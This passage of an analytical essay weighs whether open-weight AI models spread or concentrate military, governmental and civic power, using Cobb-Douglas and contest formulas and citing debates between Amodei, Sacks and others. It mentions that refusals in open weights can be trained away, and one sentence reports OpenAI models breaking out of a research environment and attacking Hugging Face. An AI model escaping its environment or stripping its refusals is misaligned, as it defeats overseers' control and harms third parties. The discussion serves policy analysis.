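Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, see the supplier's influence as a danger to the state, because a supplier can write restrictions into its model, change the model in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. They propose that armed forces design their systems to allow one model to be swapped for another, and that the state keep control of the rules, the records and the final approval of any action. They have not tested the design. Their case is reasonable for an elected government, since voters did not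 choose Anthropic to set military policy. But the same design would also help a president who wanted to use the army against the voters.

An open-weight model gives a government more independence from the vendor than an interchangeable one does. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with its own copy of the weights can use the model on its own terms, whatever the vendor's policy or finances. Much else in the paper is speculative, including the claim that the era of foundation models is over, but this point follows directly from how weights work.

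### When the model refuses

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, notes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these many hands and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks.

Copies of a model are less independent than people. If a ruler persuades one official that an order is legal, the next may still object. An argument that persuades one copy of Claude will probably persuade most of the others, so a thousand copies may offer little more protection than one. But if the copies reliably refuse, the ruler can't find a willing minority to promote, as he might among human officials.

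It is also hard to specify when a model should refuse. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, but in a constitutional crisis, people disagree about what the law is. If the model defers to the head of state, it may assist a coup. If it defers to a committee or to whoever wrote its rules, those people could use it to seize power. A model that refuses in every unclear case could halt ordinary government.

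Free copying weakens this check because someone with a copy of a model can train it further to remove its refusals, which are learned behaviour stored in the same weights as its skills. Simpler methods may be enough, as Fasano and colleagues showed with GLM-5.3. The developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts, fix the weakness and cut off the user.

Closed weights do not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful orders either, since the developer can train a version that obeys them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialized one. Only a few companies, and any government that can put enough pressure on them, can decide whether a closed model refuses such orders, while any government or other user can decide this for an open one.

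### More capacity for small states, courts and critics

The same models can do official work for people who could never afford officials. A country of 50,000 people needs trade lawyers, auditors and epidemiologists as a large one does, but has far fewer taxpayers to fund them. The earlier formula for the smallest state that can defend itself, F/t, also gives the smallest state that can afford these experts. If a basic set of experts costs $50 million a year and the government can spend $500 per inhabitant on them, the state needs at least 100,000 people. If AI cuts the cost to $10 million, it needs only 20,000. This disperses power among states, and unlike in war, a small state can benefit without outperforming another.

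Journalists could gain just as much. For the Panama Papers investigation, published in 2016, more than 350 reporters spent about a year working on 11.5 million leaked documents about offshore companies. At Moonshot's prices, Kimi K3.1 Pro could read them all and write a 100-token note on each for about $34,500, if the average document is 1,000 tokens long. Reporters would still have to check the findings and interview people. A court could use a model to compare thousands of detention orders and see whether the police had copied the same evidence into each, and an opposition party could use one to go through the whole state budget instead of a few chapters.

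Investigating corruption often requires only enough evidence to prove one case, so the government's larger data centres matter less. One proven bribe can end a minister's career, however many reports the ministry's own AI writes. Open weights help a newspaper more than a closed service does, because it can run the model on its own machines. It does not have to show a source's documents to a supplier, and the government cannot have the newspaper's account closed.

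But reporters still need somebody to give them the documents. An anonymous source provided the Panama Papers, and Felt could leak because he worked inside the FBI. A government that replaces its officials with AI will have fewer people who know its secrets and might reveal them. It may also have more complete records than any earlier government, because its systems can log every instruction. But critics will see those logs only if a law requires the government to keep them and a court can make it hand them over.

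## How the differences combine: a worked comparison

A small state and a large one can download the same AI model and use it to replace some of their soldiers, engineers and officials. Whether this narrows the gap between them depends on what else each has. A simple formula can combine the differences, though its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real army or government.

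Suppose that a state, company or armed group runs n copies of a model of quality a. K stands for all its other inputs, including people, weapons, factories and land, and α is the share of the work that AI does, between 0 and 1. Its strength is

S = (a·n)^α × K^(1−α).

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function and have long used it to describe how workers and machines produce goods together. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) uses such functions to study AI and inequality. If α is 0.8, running 10 percent more copies raises strength by about 8 percent, while 10 percent more of everything else raises it by about 2 percent.

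An actor that doubles both its copies and its other inputs becomes exactly twice as strong, so the formula has no economies of scale. Any that exist in practice, such as those from the fixed cost of a city's walls, would add to a large actor's advantage.

### Replacing people with computing

Suppose that a large actor has c times the computing of a small one, and so runs c times as many copies, and that it has k times the other inputs. If both use the same open-weight model, its quality cancels out and the large actor is stronger by a factor of

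c^α × k^(1−α).

The table gives this advantage for four pairs of actors.

| Large actor's computing (c) | Its other inputs (k) | Advantage at α = 0.2 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 100 times | 158 | 316 | 631 |
| 100 times | 100 times | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 63 | 32 | 16 |
| 1,000 times | One hundredth | 0.1 | 3.2 | 100 |

When the large actor has 1,000 times the computing, its advantage grows from 158 to 631 as AI takes over more of the work. When it has only 10 times the computing, its advantage shrinks from 63 to 16. Replacing people with AI therefore centralizes power if computing is more concentrated than whatever it replaces, and disperses it if computing is more evenly spread.

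Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much of the world's recent AI computing as China, while China has more people and a larger manufacturing industry. A rise in α would therefore favour the United States. It would also help a small state that can afford accelerators against a more populous neighbour, as robot soldiers would.

The last row could represent a government facing a mass opposition. The government has 1,000 times the computing but one person for every 100 on the other side. The opposition is 10 times as strong when people do most of the work, but the government is 100 times as strong when AI does most of it, even though both sides have the same free model.

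A country with more computing power would keep that advantage even if every country had access to the same models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines chips that could enforce international agreements, for example by limiting how capable each country's AI becomes. It notes that under such limits, a country with more computing power could still gain economic and military advantages by using its models more widely.

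Better models can also make computing more important. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, AI adds to the workers it can replace, so people still count when models are weak. Applied to strength, this changes the formula to

S = (W + a·n)^α × K^(1−α),

where W is the number of workers whom AI could replace. Suppose that the small actor has one such worker and one copy, the large actor has 100 workers and 1,000 copies, k is 100 and α is 0.8. With a useless model, the large actor is 100 times as strong. If each copy does as much as one worker, it is 391 times as strong, and if each does as much as ten, 589 times. A free upgrade for both sides can thus widen the gap, because it makes workers matter less and chips matter more.

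### An older copy

So far both actors have had the same model, but the large actor may have a newer, closed one. If the open-weight lag is six months and quality doubles every six months, the large actor's model is twice as good. In the first row of the table, with α at 0.8, this raises the large actor's advantage from 631 to about 1,100. If quality doubles every three months, the closed model is four times as good and the advantage is about 1,900. The 1.74-fold gap in task length that Mozilla calculated would give an advantage of about 980.

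These increases are smaller than the differences in model quality because AI does only 80 percent of the work. They are also small compared with the effect of the other inputs. Even if the small actor got the newest model on the day of its release, the large one would still be 631 times as strong.

### Stronger without catching up

If the small actor has one copy and one unit of other inputs, its strength is a^α. With α at 0.8, a sixteenfold improvement in quality, which takes two years at one doubling every six months, makes it about nine times as strong. If the large actor uses the same improved model, its strength grows by the same factor, from 631 to about 5,800, and the ratio between the two actors' strengths does not change.

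The economist Thomas Schelling explained why the small actor's own gain may still matter. Military force can take or hold something against an enemy's resistance, but it can also hurt the enemy. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling observed that success in taking or holding something depends on how strong the enemy is, whereas a country can usually still hurt an enemy that can hurt it back: "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." His examples include Jewish militants in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British but could hurt them enough to influence their decisions.

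Suppose an actor needs a strength of 5 to close a strait, or to do so much damage to an invader that the territory isn't worth taking. The small actor passes that level when its strength rises from 1 to 9, however strong its rival has become. A small state could deter an attack this way. An armed group that passes a similar level could shut down hospitals or, in the case that most worries Dario Amodei, release a virus.

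The rival's strength still matters. Schelling noted that a country's willingness to hurt another depends on how the other can retaliate, so a threat is less credible against an enemy that can destroy whoever carries it out. A stronger rival may also be able to block the attack, for instance by repairing its software first. Absolute strength therefore matters most where defence is difficult and the attacker has little to lose or is hard to find.

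Lower prices have a similar effect to better models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers the objection that unequal access to computing may be temporary, since expensive technologies often become cheap and widespread. It cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with about 40-fold typical of mid-range tests. If a 40-fold fall let every user run 40 times as many copies, the small actor would become about 19 times as strong. It would not gain on the large actor unless the large actor ran out of useful work for its extra copies.

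Activists may gain more from how capable their AI is than from how it compares with the government's. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and cannot trust a company with her questions. She needs a private model good enough to finish the plan by morning, regardless of the size of the government's data centre. Gladstein's organization, the Human Rights Foundation, has helped activists use AI to build tools for organizing protests and apps for the families of political prisoners. But he admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. The government may also use its own AI to find the protesters, in which case relative strength matters again.

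### When only the difference counts

A constant ratio does not always leave the weaker side's chances unchanged. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, distinguished contests in which success depends on the ratio between the two sides' resources from contests in which it depends on the difference. The formula x/(x + y) is of the first kind. A common formula of the second kind gives the side with strength x a chance of

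1/(1 + e^(y−x)),

where e is about 2.718. Suppose that two neighbours have strengths of 1 and 2, and that better models make both nine times as strong. Under the ratio rule, the weaker one wins a third of the time both before and after. Under the difference rule, its chance falls from 27 percent to about 0.01 percent. A small state that welcomes free upgrades because its rival gains only in proportion could therefore be making a serious mistake.

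The rules also differ for a side with no resources, which has no chance of winning under the ratio rule but some chance under the difference rule, as a defender might if the attacker got lost or gave up. Neither rule covers all of war, and it is hard to know in advance which one fits a particular conflict.

### When better models add nothing

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that AI can always make up for some of what an actor lacks. In the short term the scarcest input may set the limit, as in the earlier missile example, and strength is then

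S = min(a·n, K),

which means the smaller of the two. In the next table, the large actor again has 1,000 times the computing and 100 times the other inputs. The small actor has one copy and 10 units of other inputs, and the large one has 1,000 copies and 1,000 units.

| Quality of the shared model | Small actor's strength | Large actor's strength | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
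| 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The large actor is already using all its other inputs when model quality is 1, so better models add nothing to its strength. The small actor keeps gaining until quality reaches 10, when it is also using all its other inputs. Between those two levels, free upgrades disperse power by cutting the large actor's advantage from 1,000 to 100. Above 10, more missiles, fuel or trained people would help either side, but a better model would not.

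The opposite happens if the large actor has only 10 copies. At a quality of 10, the small actor has a strength of 10 and the large actor has a strength of 100. The small actor can gain nothing more, but the large actor still has unused factories and weapons. At a quality of 100, its strength reaches 1,000, so its advantage grows from 10 times to 100 times. Better models therefore help whichever side has more idle equipment, people and materials for each copy it runs.

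A government could reasonably use this formula to plan for a war next month and the Cobb-Douglas formula to plan for the next decade.

### What supporters and critics of open weights assume

Open weights can greatly reduce an advantage in model quality. Suppose that without them the small actor's model would be three years behind. If quality doubles every six months, the large actor's model would be 64 times as good, which would raise its total advantage to about 17,600. An open-weight model six months behind reduces this to 1,100. Most of the remaining advantage comes from computing and other inputs, which open weights do not equalize.

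In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, worried mainly about unequal access to models. He argued that anyone who held a powerful model's weights would have far more power than people who could reach it only through a restricted service. He thought that licensing developers would make this difference permanent, and proposed regulating harmful uses instead.

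Howard assumed that computing was spread widely enough for outsiders to build models too. He pointed out that more of the world's computing capacity was used for games than for AI, and suggested that gamers could pool their machines to train open models. He feared that attempts to control AI would leave computing "owned by an elite few". By the end of 2025, five American companies owned most of the world's AI computing, even though the United States had no licensing law for AI developers. The newest open-weight models also need far more memory than a gaming computer has. Howard's point about access is still strong, but his assumption about computing has not held up.

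More recent supporters of openness make similar claims about access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open weights lower barriers to entry, let people in developing regions adapt advanced models, and give more people influence over how society governs AI. The industry letter Microsoft published in July 2026 argues that competition between developers, cloud companies and chip makers will spread the gains. But it also asks policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, which suggests its signatories do not think open weights are enough.

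Amodei wrote on X in August 2026 that AI tends to concentrate power because models improve as developers spend more resources on them (Ma 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He agreed that open weights help somewhat, but thought they mainly "shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". His argument assumes a large c and a high α in the formula, as in the first row of the first table.

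The ownership figures support Amodei's argument where users need AI in bulk or compete directly. His argument is weaker for a journalist or a small ministry that needs only a few good answers. He also does not want computing spread everywhere, and in his July post for Anthropic he opposed selling powerful chips to China because he feared that authoritarian governments would use AI for conquest or repression. His policies would limit the power of leading American companies while keeping America's lead over China.

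David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, answered that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks's reply is a good reason to oppose giving a few companies exclusive control of models, but it does not address Amodei's claim that chip owners would keep most of the advantage even if everyone had the models.

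Some scholars reach a conclusion close to Amodei's without sharing his commercial interest. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) reviews research arguing that even fully open models do not allow meaningful participation as long as a few firms hold most of the computing power for training and inference. People may be able to use a system without having any say in its goals or design.

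### Users who cannot build the next model

The blogger Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights and would rather wait than ban them now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he recalls objecting when OpenAI planned in 2016 to share its work. At the time, he expected AI to consist of clever algorithms that anyone could use to become a leading developer. Now that progress needs so much computing power, he writes, people who download a model can "use it but not improve upon it".

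That is too strong if taken literally, since users can train a copy further for their own purposes. But few users could build its successor, so they depend on someone continuing to publish new models. Assuming the same six-month doubling time, if the small actor starts six months behind and gets no new release for two years, the large actor's model will be 32 times as good. The large actor's total advantage will rise from 1,100 to about 10,100.

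In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes reducing this dependence by creating a shared research organization with enough computing power to work on the most advanced models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. He concedes that it could not match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources would lead its researchers to find methods those developers overlook.

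If such an organization cut the lag from six months to three, the large actor's advantage would fall from 1,100 to about 830. The organization would help more if leading companies stopped publishing weights, because the lag could then grow for years without the organization's own models. But researchers would use most of its computing for training and experiments, so a small army would still have to find its own chips to run the finished models.

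### Obedient copies

Another argument is that large actors will gain the most from AI because it is easier to control than people. A large organization has to persuade, pay and supervise thousands of people, who may misunderstand their orders or pursue their own interests. The owner of an AI model can choose its training, test it in millions of situations and change it if it misbehaves. Large actors could then buy loyal work on a scale that no employer or government has managed.

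Suppose an organization with a thousand times as many workers as a smaller one gets only 250 times as much done, because managing them takes so much effort. With k at 100 and α at 0.8, its advantage is about 210. If it replaces the workers with AI copies that need no such management, its advantage rises to 631. AI would thus remove a disadvantage of size that has protected small organizations.

Companies have less control over current models than the argument assumes. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a research environment, and Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. But developers have strong reasons to improve their control, and better control would help whoever runs the most copies.

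### Alliances, law, legitimacy and mistakes

The formula treats each actor separately. If 20 small states pooled all their computing and other inputs to act as one, the large actor's advantage over them would fall from 631 to 32. They might find this as hard as the Italian cities did, since each would prefer the others to contribute. A small state can also draw on the resources of a large ally. Clancy and Naugle include this in their account of AI competition, in which a country may use foreign models and data centres and recruit skilled workers from abroad.

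The formula also leaves out laws that stop an actor from using its strength. Amodei compares good regulation to a court system, which can protect a weak person better than a mob would. He cites California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as a rule that burdens leading developers more than their challengers. Sacks replies that a regulator would make developers wait a long time for approval and handicap the United States against China. A law like SB 53 can spread power among companies while giving more of it to the government.

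A government that its people reject has to use much of its strength to guard buildings, watch opponents and replace officials who resign, while one they regard as legitimate can use most of its strength for other things. The formula gives both governments the same S. It also leaves out any struggle within an actor, so a state looks just as strong whether a parliament, a president or a few engineers control its AI.

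An army that runs a thousand copies of a faulty model can strike the wrong targets much faster than an army that runs one copy, and make new enemies with each strike. A large actor can run more tests. It may also survive an error that would destroy a small one, but only if its leaders discover the error and are willing to stop.
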